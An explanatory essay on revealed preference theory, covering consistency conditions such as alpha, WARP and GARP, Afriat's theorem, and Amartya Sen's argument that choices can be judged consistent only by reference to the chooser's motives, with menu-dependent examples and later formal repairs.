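# Does Consistent Choice Reveal What a Chooser Values?

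## What do tests of consistent choice check?

Revealed preference theory is the branch of economics that infers preferences from choices. An observer records what someone chooses from various sets of options, checks whether the choices are consistent and, if they are, constructs a ranking of the options that would have led to them. The American economist Paul Samuelson founded the theory in a 1938 article, *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*, with shoppers in mind. Researchers have since given the same kind of test to children, animals and language models, and often treat a pass as evidence that the chooser values some outcomes above others. The tests compare choices only with other choices and don't consider motives. The economist Amartya Sen, who proved some of the theory's main results, came to think that no pattern of choices counts as consistent or inconsistent until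 one knows something about the chooser's motives.

### Menus and rankings

A *menu* is the set of options from which someone chooses, and a *choice function* is a rule that states which option or options the chooser takes from each menu. The rule must give at least one option for every menu. If it gives several, that usually means the chooser would be content with any of them. An apple, a pear and an orange form four menus with more than one option (three pairs and the full set), so a choice function for these fruits can be written as a list with four entries. Any such list counts as a choice function, even if the choices seem odd.

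Consistency conditions rule out some of the lists. Under *contraction consistency*, or property alpha, someone who takes an option from a large menu also takes it from any smaller menu that contains it. *Le comportement et le concept de choix* (Baccelli, 2013) gives the example of someone who takes the apple from an apple, a pear and an orange, and so also takes the apple when only the apple and the pear are available. Under *expansion consistency*, or property gamma, someone who takes an option from each of several menus also takes it from the menu that combines them. A person who takes the apple over the pear, and the apple over the orange, must therefore count the apple among the acceptable choices when all three are available.

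A chooser can satisfy either condition and break the other. In an example adapted from *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions* (Brandt and Dong, 2022), a chooser takes the apple over the pear, the apple over the orange and the pear over the orange, but would accept either the apple or the pear from the full bowl. Gamma holds, but alpha fails because the pear is acceptable in the full bowl and not once the orange is removed. In the opposite case, the chooser would accept either the apple or the pear from that pair, takes each of them over the orange, and takes only the pear from the full bowl. Alpha holds, but gamma fails because the apple is acceptable in both of its pairs and not in the full bowl.

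Sen proved in 1971 that, when the options are finite in number and the observer knows the choice from every menu, a single fixed ranking can generate the choice function if and only if the function satisfies alpha and gamma. We can build the ranking from choices between pairs of options. The apple ranks at least as high as the pear if the chooser takes the apple when only those two are on offer. By alpha, if the chooser takes an option from a large menu, they also take it when it is paired with any rival from that menu. By gamma, if they take an option in every such pairing, they also take it from the large menu, because the pairs together make up that menu. So from any menu the chooser takes exactly the options that no rival there outranks. The ranking cannot contain a cycle, such as apple over pear, pear over orange and orange over apple, because alpha would then leave nothing to take from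 a menu of all three.

A "ranking" here compares every pair of options and contains no circle of strict preferences, but unlike a ranking in the usual sense, it need not be transitive. For example, someone who likes coffee less sweet may be able to taste a difference of two spoonfuls of sugar but not of one. Offered cups with one and two spoonfuls, this person accepts either, and the same is true of cups with two and three. Offered cups with one and three, they take the cup with one. From a tray with all three, they accept the cup with one or the cup with two. These choices satisfy alpha and gamma, but no *utility function*, which gives each option a number, higher for better, can reproduce them. The first two pairs require all three cups to have the same number, while the third requires the one-spoonful cup to have a higher number than the three-spoonful cup. Brandt and Dong explain that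 guaranteeing a transitive ranking requires replacing gamma with a stronger condition called beta-plus. Under beta-plus, if a menu shrinks but still contains at least one option that was acceptable on the larger menu, the chooser accepts nothing from the smaller menu that was unacceptable on the larger one. The coffee drinker violates this condition by accepting the three-spoonful cup once the one-spoonful cup is removed from the tray.

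Under Samuelson's own condition, the *weak axiom of revealed preference* or WARP, a chooser who takes x and leaves y from one menu never takes y and leaves x from another. Someone violates WARP by taking the pear and leaving the apple in the full bowl, then taking the apple and leaving the pear when the orange has gone. In *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, Bossert and Suzumura (2009) use a stricter version for choosers who may accept several options. Once such a chooser has accepted x and rejected y, y is never acceptable while x is available. The coffee drinker satisfies WARP but not the stricter version. When the chooser takes exactly one option from every menu, the two versions are equivalent and alpha alone is enough for a transitive ranking.

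All this depends on seeing every menu. Suppose an observer sees only choices from the three pairs, and the chooser takes apple over pear, pear over orange, and orange over apple. No two of these menus contain the same two fruits, so the choices cannot violate WARP, and they don't violate alpha or gamma either. The inconsistency appears only when the chooser picks from all three fruits, because whichever fruit it takes was rejected in favor of another in one of the pairs. Three options form only four menus of two or more, but ten form 1,013, and real records of choice nearly always leave many menus out.

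### Purchases at different prices

A shopper's menu consists of every *bundle* (a list of quantities, such as four loaves and two cheeses) that the shopper could have afforded. The menu contains infinitely many bundles, but an observer sees only what the shopper bought on a handful of occasions. Prices help the observer identify some of the bundles the shopper could have bought instead. If a shopper buys one bundle when another would have cost no more, economists call the purchased bundle *revealed preferred* to the other, and strictly so if the other would have cost less.

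A buyer faces prices of 2 for bread and 1 for cheese and buys four loaves and two cheeses, or (4,2). Later the prices are 1 and 2, and the buyer chooses (2,4). Each purchase costs 10, when the other bundle would have cost 8. Each bundle is therefore strictly revealed preferred to the other, which violates WARP. No utility function that rises with the quantities can account for these choices. On the first occasion the buyer could have afforded (2,4) plus a little more of both goods, so (4,2) must have the higher utility, but the same reasoning puts (2,4) higher on the second occasion. The buyer has also wasted money, because buying the same two bundles in the opposite order would have cost 16 instead of 20.

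Comparing purchases two at a time can miss the problem. EconPort, an online teaching resource for economics, describes three purchases that pass WARP but still form a circle. The table gives a small example of this with three goods and three bundles: A = (1,0,1), B = (1,1,0) and C = (0,1,1).

| Prices of the three goods | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | Buyer takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2,3) | 4 | 3 | 5 | A |
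| (3,1,2) | 5 | 4 | 3 | B |
| (2,3,1) | 3 | 5 | 4 | C |

The buyer takes A when B was cheaper, B when C was cheaper, and C when A was cheaper. No two of these choices contradict each other, because the buyer could not afford A when taking B, B when taking C, or C when taking A. But no utility function fits all three choices, since it would have to rank A above B, B above C and C above A. The example needs a third good. Bossert and Suzumura recount that Rose showed in 1958 that WARP rules out such cycles when there are two goods, and Gale showed in 1960 that it does not when there are three.

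The *generalized axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, applies to chains of purchases, of any length, in which each bundle is revealed preferred to the next. It rules out chains whose last bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the first, but it allows ties. For example, a buyer might face prices of 1 and 1 on two days and buy (2,4) on one day and (4,2) on the other. Both bundles cost 6, so each is revealed preferred to the other, though neither strictly. Under GARP, the buyer counts as indifferent between them. Under an older condition, the strong axiom, the same choices are a contradiction. According to *Transitivity of preferences*, the difference is that GARP allows for consumers whose indifference curves have flat stretches. A buyer either passes or fails GARP, and economists have separate measures of how badly a buyer fails.

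Sydney Afriat published a theorem in 1967 showing that a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if there is a continuous, increasing utility function for which every purchase was the best the buyer could afford. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) gives a modern statement and proof. Requiring the utility function to be concave as well, so that a mixture of two bundles has at least the corresponding average of their utilities, does not cause any more records to fail.

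Afriat's proof also yields a recipe for such a function. For each purchase t, look for a number u_t and a positive number λ_t such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t × (cost of bundle s at the prices of purchase t − cost of bundle t at those prices).

Numbers of this kind exist exactly when the record satisfies GARP, and finding them is a routine computation. Let the buyer of bread and cheese purchase the same bundles the other way round, (2,4) at prices (2,1) and (4,2) at prices (1,2). Each purchase now costs 8, and the bundle left behind would have cost 10. Setting both u's to 0 and both λ's to 1 satisfies the inequalities, since 0 is no greater than 2. The recipe then gives a loaves and b cheeses the utility

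U(a,b) = the smaller of 2a + b − 8 and a + 2b − 8.

Both purchases have a utility of 0, and nothing else within the buyer's budget on either day has a higher utility. Raising the first u to 1 gives a function that ranks (2,4) above (4,2), while raising the second u instead gives one that ranks (4,2) above (2,4). All three functions reproduce both purchases, so the record passes the test but doesn't determine which bundle the buyer likes better.

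The test also assumes that the buyer prefers more to less, or at least that every bundle has a slightly better one close by. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that without some such restriction the theory has no testable content, because a utility function that gives every bundle the same number fits every possible record, even that of the buyer who spent 20 instead of 16. A buyer can fail GARP only because the economist has already ruled out total indifference.

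### Behaviour explained by behaviour

The tests emerged as economists gradually moved away from psychology. For Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century, utility was a quantity of pleasure and pain that one could in principle calculate. According to Blume and Easley's *Rationality* (2007), economists had generally recognized by the 1930s that the theory of demand needs only the order of a consumer's preferences, not amounts of satisfaction. Samuelson thought that economists had not gone far enough. In the 1938 article, Samuelson argued that if nobody can observe utility by introspection, nobody can observe a consumer's rates of indifference between goods either, and that explanations in those terms are circular. Samuelson wanted a theory "freed from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" that started from WARP, a condition on purchases.

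The British economist Ian Little took the aim further in *A reformulation of the theory of consumer's behaviour* (1949), where he called the new approach scientifically more respectable. In a passage that Bossert and Suzumura quote, he said that it must be possible to explain consistent behaviour "without reference to anything other than behaviour".

WARP did not imply everything that utility theory implied about demand. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the condition from pairs of purchases to chains, which made it strong enough to guarantee that an ordinal utility function exists. The theory that was meant to do without utility had turned out to be equivalent to utility theory. Bossert and Suzumura write that, measured against the theory's declared purpose, this looks like "a pathetic collapse", though they add that one should have expected it. Samuelson had written in 1948 that a consumer's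 market behaviour reveals a preference pattern, "if there is such a consistent pattern", which already sounds like a theory about preferences. He may never have been as hostile to preferences as the famous phrase suggests. In *Not a behaviorist*, Moscati (2019) finds Samuelson advocating an ordinal-utility approach from about the middle of 1938, and calls the usual picture of a young behaviourist misleading.

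### Three claims that a pass can seem to support

The theorem shows that choices that satisfy GARP fit a utility function. It does not show that the chooser has the preferences the function describes or that the chooser is rational, though both are easy to infer.

A function that fits is called an *as-if utility* because it reproduces the choices, whether or not anything like it produced them. For many purposes an economist needs nothing more. *GARP for Kids* says that when choices satisfy GARP, "we lose nothing by using standard economic models". But this fit concerns only the recorded choices. Blume and Easley describe the recovered ranking as just another way of writing down the choice function, and they conclude that knowing someone chose consistently from one collection of menus allows an observer to infer nothing about a menu outside it. Economists routinely make such inferences. According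 to Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, they estimate a utility function from the choices they have and use it to predict the ones they lack. The prediction requires a further assumption, that whatever lay behind the recorded choices will still be there for the new ones, and no consistency test on the recorded choices can establish this.

To say that a chooser has certain preferences, as most people use the word, is to say something about what lay behind the choices. Suppose someone always takes the item whose name comes first in the alphabet. Offered apples, oranges and pears, this person takes the apple whenever there is one, and otherwise takes the orange over the pear. These choices satisfy alpha, gamma and WARP, and a utility of 3 for the apple, 2 for the orange and 1 for the pear reproduces them exactly, but it would be strange to conclude that the person likes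 apples. One can avoid this objection by holding that preferences in economics simply *are* patterns of choice. Beck distinguishes this thesis from the thesis that choices are the only evidence economics should use, and from revealed preference as a research programme, which derives utility functions from choices. If preferences are patterns of choice, the alphabetical chooser does prefer apples in the economist's sense, but the preference no longer explains why the person took the apple.

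Consistency is also different from rationality. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* describes the common inference that someone who takes x over y on one occasion and y over x on the next is inconsistent, and therefore irrational. This inference confuses two kinds of coherence that Baccelli distinguishes: vertical coherence, between each choice and the desires and beliefs behind it, and horizontal coherence, between one choice and another. GARP and related tests check horizontal coherence. A person who wants to lose weight but takes the largest dessert from every menu has it, even though the choices conflict with the goal. The buyer with the two contradictory purchases may have had guests on one of the days, so each purchase could still fit what the buyer wanted at the time.

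The usual argument for tying consistency to rationality is the *money pump*. Bossert and Suzumura take an example from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, in which a Mr. Jones prefers property A to B, B to C and C to A. Jones owns A, and an estate agent offers him C in exchange for A and a small premium. He accepts, then trades C for B and B for A, paying another premium each time. He ends up with A again, having paid three premiums. The story gives Jones a good reason to reconsider his preferences, provided that he really holds them and they don't change during the trading. Blume and Easley accept the argument only as advice about how to choose, which they sum up as "you wouldn't fall into this trap, would you?" They think economics textbooks are wrong to offer it as grounds for believing that actual consumers have transitive preferences.

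## Why did Sen say that consistency means nothing without a motive?

Mr. Jones loses money because he would rather have each property he is offered than the one he owns. If we knew only about the trades and the premiums, we couldn't tell whether anything had gone wrong. He might enjoy haggling, or want the estate agent's goodwill. Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that no test that compares choices only with other choices can tell us whether anything has gone wrong. He called the idea that choices can be consistent or inconsistent by themselves "essentially confused".

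### Statements and acts

Two statements contradict each other when they cannot both be true, as with "the apple is better than the pear" and "the pear is better than the apple". Acts, such as taking an apple, are neither true nor false. Someone can take the apple when a bowl holds an apple and a pear, and take the pear when the bowl also holds an orange. These two choices violate both WARP and alpha, but they don't logically contradict each other.

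The two choices contradict each other only if we make assumptions about the chooser. Suppose that people who take one fruit think it better than every fruit they leave. The first choice then implies that the chooser thinks the apple better than the pear, and the second implies the reverse. Both cannot be true at once, so the choices conflict if we also assume that the chooser's opinion of the two fruits stays the same from one menu to the next. The choice function contains neither assumption, because it lists only the menus and what the chooser took from each.

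Satisfying the condition can be a mistake if the chooser has a different aim. Suppose Ann is taller than Ben, Ben is taller than Cara, and a child is asked to point to the second tallest person in the room. When all three are there, the child points to Ben. Ann leaves, and the child points to Cara. The child has picked Ben from the larger group and passed him over in the smaller one, which violates alpha, yet both answers are right. A child who kept pointing to Ben would satisfy alpha and get the second answer wrong. If the question had been who is tallest, alpha would be a fair check, since the tallest person in a group is still the tallest after someone else leaves. An observer who sees only the pointing doesn't know which question the child is answering, and so doesn't know whether to apply alpha.

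Sen first made the point against Samuelson, in the 1973 article *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*. Preferring x to y conflicts with preferring y to x, he wrote, but if choice has nothing to do with preference, choosing x on one occasion and y on another need not conflict. The choices look inconsistent only because of "the peep into the head of the consumer", which Samuelson had set out to avoid. If choices express preferences, the theory still relies on the concept it was supposed to replace. If they don't, it is hard to see why a rational person should obey WARP. Sen noticed that economists tended to assume a connection between choice and preference without saying so. Even Little, who wanted to explain behaviour by behaviour alone, held that people are generally happier the more they can have what they would choose.

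In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen added a problem about time. An observer who compares two purchases has to assume that the shopper's tastes did not change in between, which is safer if the purchases are close together. But purchases made close together may complement each other. Someone who takes bread over cheese in the morning and cheese over bread in the afternoon may want both for dinner. The observer therefore needs some idea of what the shopper is doing to decide whether the purchases conflict.

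The 1993 article began as "Consistency", Sen's 1984 presidential address to the Econometric Society. Between the two, Sen argued against alpha in a lecture, *Freedom of Choice* (1987), by appealing to the value of freedom. People may care about having options as well as about what they end up with, so losing an option they would have turned down anyway can give them a reason to choose differently. That argument doesn't apply to a chooser who doesn't care about freedom. The 1993 argument does, because it depends only on the need for some aim, whatever it is, to judge whether choices are consistent.

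### Two theses

Sen did not retract his 1971 theorem or any of the other mathematics. Baccelli points out that the 1993 article criticizes a use of conditions such as alpha, not their content. In that article, Sen describes alpha as a form of internal "correspondence", a relation between one part of a choice function and another, and denies that such a relation is automatically a requirement of consistency.

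Baccelli separates two theses in the article. The negative thesis is that no formal condition on choices binds every rational chooser. Alpha is the obvious condition to attack because it is the weakest standard condition and looks very hard to reject. If a sensible person can break alpha, any condition that includes it has exceptions too. Sen's examples of a polite guest at a fruit bowl, an invitation to tea and a person who fasts are all meant to show sensible people breaking alpha.

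The positive thesis is that a chooser has to satisfy a formal condition only given certain assumptions about preference. One part of this thesis is that we have to look outside the choices to decide whether they are consistent, which Baccelli thinks few people would dispute. The other part is that we have to look at what the chooser wants, not just what the chooser believes. Sen lists motivations, objectives and principles as what lies outside the choices, and Baccelli counts all of these as preference in a broad sense.

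The negative thesis does not follow from the positive one. Suppose that all rational people, whatever they wanted, ranked their options in a way that never depended on the menu. Every rational chooser would then have to satisfy alpha, but only because of this fact about their preferences, and no one could explain what was wrong with violating alpha without appealing to that fact. The positive thesis would be true and the negative thesis false. Sen therefore needs his examples as well as the contrast between statements and acts. The contrast shows that alpha depends on an interpretation, but only an example can show that some rational person has good reason to violate it.

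Baccelli accepts the positive thesis but doubts the negative one. He suspects that a coherent chooser always satisfies alpha with respect to something, though perhaps something more complicated than the fruits an observer writes down. For instance, the child in the example always points to the same place in the order of height, even though the person in that place changes. We need to know something about the chooser's preferences to find out what the chooser is consistent about, so Baccelli's doubt about the negative thesis further supports the positive one.

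In *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009) distinguish *goal rationality*, whether a person's aims are reasonable, from *structural rationality*, whether the person's choices are coherent given those aims. One could argue that a person who would torture more animals, other things being equal, has irrational goals. Economics generally doesn't judge people's goals and asks only about structural rationality. They argue that this restriction doesn't avoid Sen's objection, because choices that are coherent given one set of goals may be incoherent given another.

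Sen's reasoning about the fruit bowl has three steps. The guest's choices of fruit violate alpha. Once we learn that the guest cares about manners as well as fruit, the behaviour no longer seems irrational. So whether the violation suggests irrationality depends on what we know about the guest's concerns. The argument holds however rare such guests are. A guest with no manners and no settled taste could make exactly the same choices, and we could not tell the two guests apart from their choices alone.

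We could also drop the claim about rationality and treat alpha as a prediction about what people will do. Bhattacharyya and colleagues think this raises the same problem in another form. An economist has to list the options before testing anything, and a list such as "eat an apple, eat a mango" assumes that the chooser cares only about which fruit they eat. If the choices violate alpha, the economist can't tell from the violation alone whether the prediction is wrong or the list left out something that mattered to the chooser.

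### Choosing the worst every time

Sen also described the opposite case, in which the choices pass every consistency test but the chooser still seems irrational. In *On Ethics and Economics* (1987), he imagined a person who always does the exact opposite of what would achieve the things they want and value. Sen thought this person could hardly count as rational, even if an observer felt a certain astonished admiration.

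Suppose this person values an apple at 3, a pear at 2 and an orange at 1, and always takes the fruit they value least. They take the orange from every menu that includes it, and the pear when only the apple and the pear are available. If we put a minus sign in front of each value, the scores become −3, −2 and −1, and the chosen fruit always has the highest score on its menu. The choices therefore satisfy alpha, gamma, beta-plus and WARP. An economist who builds a ranking from them will put the orange first and the apple last, the reverse of the person's own ranking. Seeing more choices would not correct the economist's ranking, because the record already covers every menu that these three fruits can form.

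In the earlier example of someone who chooses alphabetically, the recovered ranking had nothing to do with what the person liked. Here the ranking is the exact reverse of what the person values, so an observer who knew that could recover the person's values by inverting it. But the observer would have to learn about the reversal from something other than the choices, such as what the person says or how they react to getting the orange.

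A mistake about the options can produce the same record. A diner who wants mild food wrongly believes that more chilli symbols mean a milder dish, so when ordering a week of meals in advance, the diner picks the hottest dish from every menu. The choices are sensible given that belief, but they look just like those of someone who loves chilli.

People who hold that preferences are just patterns of choice would say that Sen's case is impossible, since anyone who always takes the orange prefers oranges. This reply is coherent, but it makes consistency harder to defend as a standard of rationality. If a ranking only summarizes someone's choices, then a person whose choices fit no ranking merely lacks such a summary, and it is not obvious why that should be a fault. Mr. Jones's cycle looked foolish in the money pump because he wanted to keep his money. To explain what is wrong with breaking WARP,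 its defenders have to appeal to such aims, which people have apart from the choices being tested. But people who have such aims can also consistently choose against them.

Despite this, Sen did not reject the idea that rational people maximize something. According to *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, he held that internal consistency is neither necessary nor sufficient for maximization to make sense. The polite guest also maximizes, but by a ranking that changes with the menu. Sen's point was that "for each menu there is a clear and cogent ordering". The standard conditions go further and require the same ordering for every menu.

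### Doing without internal consistency

The formal part of the 1993 article is about groups. The economist Kenneth Arrow had proved in 1951 that, when there are at least three options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet four conditions. Sen (2008), in *Social choice*, lists them as unrestricted domain (the rule must work for any combination of individual rankings), the Pareto principle (it must rank x above y whenever everyone does), independence of irrelevant alternatives (it must rank x against y only by how individuals rank those two) and non-dictatorship (no one person may always decide). Arrow also required the result to be a proper ranking, so that the group's choices from different menus would fit together. Majority voting can fail this requirement, since three voters may produce majorities for apple over pear, pear over orange and orange over apple.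 Sen's extension imposes no condition of internal consistency on the group's choices, and the impossibility still follows. The theorem therefore can't be avoided by saying that a group, unlike a person, has no need to choose consistently. The extension shows that one of the best-known results in the field doesn't depend on internal consistency. It doesn't prove that internal consistency is a confused idea, because the theorem would hold even if the idea were sound.

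Two years later Sen returned to the subject in an essay titled *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, and answered yes. His argument also covered conditions for choice under uncertainty, such as the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, someone who would choose A over B if it rained, and also if it stayed dry, should choose A over B before knowing the weather. Sen accepted that there are pragmatic reasons to go on using such conditions, but he argued that no one can defend them, or even interpret them properly, without referring to something outside the choices. For example, an economist with good evidence that some shoppers have steady tastes and care only about the goods they take home can reasonably use WARP to check for mistakes, because that evidence gives a reason to regard a violation as a mistake.

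Some defenders of standard theory accept this point. Dowding (2002), in *Revealed Preference and External Reference*, agrees that we have to look at people's motives to tell whether they are behaving inconsistently, because any explanation in terms of intentions has to refer to the context of the choice. But Dowding denies that this puts Sen at odds with standard utility theory. How much of the theory has to change depends on why sensible people violate conditions like alpha, and on whether economists can allow for their reasons while keeping the conditions.

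## How can a sensible choice depend on what else is on the menu?

In Sen's examples of sensible people breaking alpha, the chooser takes x when only x and y are available, but takes y when z is available too. Baccelli writes this pattern out in symbols. The table lists three of Sen's examples and an older one, the diner, which Howard Raiffa and the psychologist Duncan Luce published in 1957.

| Chooser | Smaller menu | Takes | Added to the menu | Now takes |
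|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner guest | one apple, nothing | nothing | a second apple | either apple |
| Person invited to tea | tea, staying home | tea | cocaine | staying home |
| Person who fasts | a little food, no food | a little food | a full meal | no food |
| Diner | fish, steak | fish | frog's legs and snails | steak |

In every row, the chooser accepts something from the larger menu that they turned down on the smaller one. Under alpha, a diner who orders steak from the long menu has to order it from the short one too.

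### Manners, information and refusal

The dinner guest would like an apple but thinks it rude to take the last one. If there are two, the guest can take one and leave one for somebody else. Sen, quoted in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008), writes that the guest who leaves the last apple "decides to behave decently".

The person invited to tea barely knows the host, and learns something about the host from the offer of cocaine. Sen called this the epistemic value of a menu. Bossert and Suzumura show that both choices can come from a single, unchanging ranking of outcomes. Suppose the person's ranking, from best to worst, is having tea in a home without cocaine, staying at home, having tea in a home where people take cocaine, and taking cocaine. On the short menu, accepting the invitation could lead to either kind of tea, and the person thinks the risk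 is worth taking. On the long menu, accepting tea can lead only to the worse kind, so the person stays at home.

The diner reasons in the same way. In Bhattacharyya and colleagues' version, a customer in an unfamiliar restaurant orders fish because a poor kitchen would ruin a steak. The waiter then adds that the restaurant also serves frog's legs and fried snails. In the customer's experience, only good restaurants serve those, so the customer switches to steak.

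Baccelli objects that the tea example violates alpha only if the menus come in a certain order. If the host offers cocaine the first time but not the second, the person will stay at home both times, because by the second invitation they know what the host is like. They would do the same if they saw the two menus together. A choice function doesn't put menus in order, so Baccelli thinks the example has limited force against alpha. But we can also read a choice function as a list of what someone would do if each menu were the only one they ever saw. On that reading the order doesn't matter, and the violation remains.

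Fasting is harder to interpret. In Sen's example, going without food loses its point when there is no proper meal to refuse. Baccelli warns against two readings that would make the example useless. One is that onlookers can't tell fasting from starving when food is short, which is a problem for the onlookers, not the person fasting. The other is that fasting is impossible without a full meal to turn down. In that case fasting isn't on the smaller menu, so alpha doesn't apply.

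Sen has a similar example that avoids both problems. Under an authoritarian government, someone reads the official newspaper when they could instead read a dissident paper or neither. Once the government bans the dissident paper, they read neither, because they don't want anyone else to choose for them. Baccelli suggests that such people care about which menu they have. Given a choice between the two menus in the table, the person who fasts would choose the one with the full meal, though they wouldn't eat it. Their choices between menus could satisfy alpha even though their choices of food do not.

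Bhattacharyya and colleagues ask whether we can state what the chooser cares about without mentioning the menu. We can for the diner, who wants a well-cooked steak, and for the person invited to tea, who wants to avoid drug users. The menu changes only what they believe about their options. But the rule "don't take the last apple" makes no sense without reference to the other fruit in the basket. We can also tell these cases apart by giving the chooser more information. A diner who hears from a trusted friend that the kitchen is excellent will order steak from either menu, but no facts about apples will persuade the polite guest to take the last one.

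What a chooser cares about can depend on the menu even when manners aren't involved. Luce and Raiffa also described an arbitrator who considers how far each side falls short of the most it could have got. Suppose the arbitrator is dividing 10 points between two people and wants their shortfalls to be equal. If every division is possible, each person gets 5, which is 5 short of the maximum of 10. Now suppose the first person can get at most 5. An equal split would give the first person their maximum and leave the second 5 short, so the arbitrator instead gives the first person 2.5 and the second 7.5, leaving each 2.5 short. This violates alpha, because the arbitrator no longer chooses the equal split even though it is still available.

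### The second-largest slice

Sen also describes a guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake, perhaps to avoid looking greedy. If the slices weigh 40, 60, 80 and 100 grams, the guest takes the 80-gram slice. Without the 100-gram slice, the guest would take the 60-gram one, and without the 80-gram slice as well, the 40-gram one. Each time the largest slice is removed, the guest gives up the slice they would have chosen before, even though it is still available, and takes a smaller one. The rule is easy to learn, but it breaks alpha repeatedly when there are many slices.

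*Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) proposes measuring how far a set of choices is from fitting a single ranking. The measure is the smallest number of rankings needed for every choice to be the best on its menu according to at least one of them. The diner's choices require two, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without, which matches the explanation we would give anyway.

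The cake rule doesn't come out so neatly. With N slices, the guest needs the base-2 logarithm of N, rounded up, which is two rankings for four slices and ten for a thousand. For the four slices above, these two rankings are enough, with the best slice first:

- 80, 100, 40, 60
- 60, 40, 100, 80

Whichever slice the guest takes from any plate made up of these slices, it ranks first in at least one of the two rankings. But neither ranking describes anything the guest wants, and an observer who found them would be further from the truth than one who asked the guest.

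A voter who always picks the middle candidate from left to right needs even more rankings. Kalai and colleagues show that with 10,000 possible candidates, this voter needs more than 9,400. Nobody who takes one option from each menu needs more than N − 1 rankings for N options, and when N is large, almost all possible choice functions need that many. By this measure, the voter looks nearly as disorderly as someone with no rule at all. Kalai and colleagues admit that their approach is crude. They agree with Sen that if an economist's description of the options leaves out people's motives, the economist should correct it, whether or not the choices break alpha.

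They also mention economist Daniel McFadden's remark that people in restaurants tend to order the second-cheapest wine. They treat this as an anecdote, but it shows that people could follow the same rule for different reasons. The guest with the cake is worried about looking greedy, while the person ordering wine may suspect that the cheapest bottle is undrinkable. If that person tried the cheapest wine and liked it, they might order it next time, but the guest would still leave the largest slice, however good the cake was.

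### When only the description changes

Sen distinguished menu dependence from *framing*, in which a change of wording leads people to choose differently among the same options. For example, a shopper might buy a yoghurt labelled "90% fat-free" but not the same yoghurt labelled "10% fat". The shopper has the same options both times, whereas one of the dinner guest's baskets contains an extra apple.

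The two also differ formally. A choice function gives one answer for each menu, so the guest's choices form a choice function that violates alpha. The shopper's choices don't form one, because the shopper gives two answers for the same menu. The shopper will probably want to change one of those choices after realizing that the labels mean the same thing, whereas the guest has no reason to change either choice after seeing the two baskets side by side.

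But a change of choice isn't sensible just because the menu really has changed. Kalai and colleagues describe someone who does the most moral thing available unless it would cost too much, in which case they do whatever suits them best. If this person can give $10 to charity or nothing, they give $10. If they can also give $10,000, which would ruin them, they give nothing. There is a new option, so this isn't framing, but it is hard to see why an option they were never going to take should excuse them from giving $10. Decoy effects raise the same doubt. People and some animals switch between two options when someone adds a third that is plainly worse than one of them. The polite guest's choices are sensible because the guest has a good reason to care about the second apple.

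### Writing the reason into the theory

Bossert and Suzumura handle such choices by keeping a single ranking and adding a norm. They represent the norm as a list of pairs, each with a menu and an option the chooser must not take from it. The dinner guest's list has one entry, which forbids taking the apple when the menu is one apple or nothing. The norm must leave at least one permitted option on every menu. Choices are *norm-conditionally rationalizable* if there is a fixed ranking under which the chooser always takes the best permitted option. The guest's choices meet this definition with a ranking that puts the two apples level with each other and above taking nothing.

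This changes what an observer can infer from a choice. In the standard theory, a guest who takes nothing reveals that they prefer taking nothing to taking the apple. In the revised theory, someone who takes x reveals only that they consider x at least as good as the other permitted options. The norm forbade taking the last apple, so by leaving it the guest reveals nothing about how much they like apples.

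Bossert and Suzumura also prove that a transitive ranking fits a person's choices under the norm if and only if those choices pass the following test. Say that x is linked to y if the chooser took x from some menu on which y was permitted. If x is permitted on a menu, and chains of links lead from x to every permitted option there, the chooser must accept x from that menu. When the norm forbids nothing, this is the test that the economist Marcel Richter had already given for the standard theory. Bossert and Suzumura acknowledge that Sen took a step in this direction in 1997, with the idea that people first narrow a menu to the options they consider permissible and then choose from those.

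An observer must know the norm beforehand to use this test. An observer who can make up the norm afterwards can explain any choices by supposing that it forbade everything the chooser left. The chooser could then be indifferent between all the options and still pass. *Norm Based Rationalization and the uniqueness of External Norm* (Yamamori, 2013) gives the conditions under which a choice function fits exactly one norm. A chooser who takes a single option from every menu can't meet them. The norm that forbids every rejected option fits those choices, but we can always get a second norm that fits by permitting one rejected option on one menu and supposing that the chooser ranks it below the option taken there.

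The observer may also need to know things that aren't on any menu. Bhattacharyya and colleagues imagine a host who mentions that she bought the pears but grew the apples herself, with great care. Taking a pear might then be rude, no matter how many there are.

They also object that Bossert and Suzumura assume people never break the norm. Someone who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years might take the last mango at a party, though they would leave the last pear. This person cares about manners, but also about other things. The idea of forbidden options also doesn't fit Luce and Raiffa's arbitrator, who weighs shortfalls and treats no particular division as forbidden. Bhattacharyya and colleagues offer a more general repair, which is to redescribe the options.

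Bossert and Suzumura hoped for a "peaceful co-existence" between their theory and Sen's criticism. Bhattacharyya and colleagues reply that no such repair, including their own, weakens the criticism, because economists can make the repair only if they already know what the chooser cares about. Their view is supported by the fact that economists are free to invent norms after seeing the choices.

Other economists have kept the menus as they are and replaced the rule "take the best". In 1996 Nick Baigent and Wulf Gaertner gave axioms for never choosing the uniquely largest item. If one item is larger than all the others, the chooser takes the largest of the rest. If several tie for largest, the chooser may take any of them. Bossert and Suzumura point out that this rule suits cake better than fruit. A guest who prefers apples would have to take the orange when offered one apple and one orange,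 but manners hardly require that when everyone else may prefer oranges. Gaertner and Yongsheng Xu later gave similar axioms for choosing the median.

With these axioms, an observer can check whether some ranking of the items fits the choices under the rule. The observer doesn't need to know the ranking in advance but does need to decide which rule to test, and may need large menus to tell one rule from another. A guest who follows the second-largest rule takes the smaller of two slices, and so does someone who wants as little cake as possible. With three slices, the guest takes the middle one and the other person takes the smallest. But someone who always takes the median slice also takes the middle one of three. Telling that person from the guest takes five slices, where the guest chooses the second-largest and the other person chooses the third-largest.

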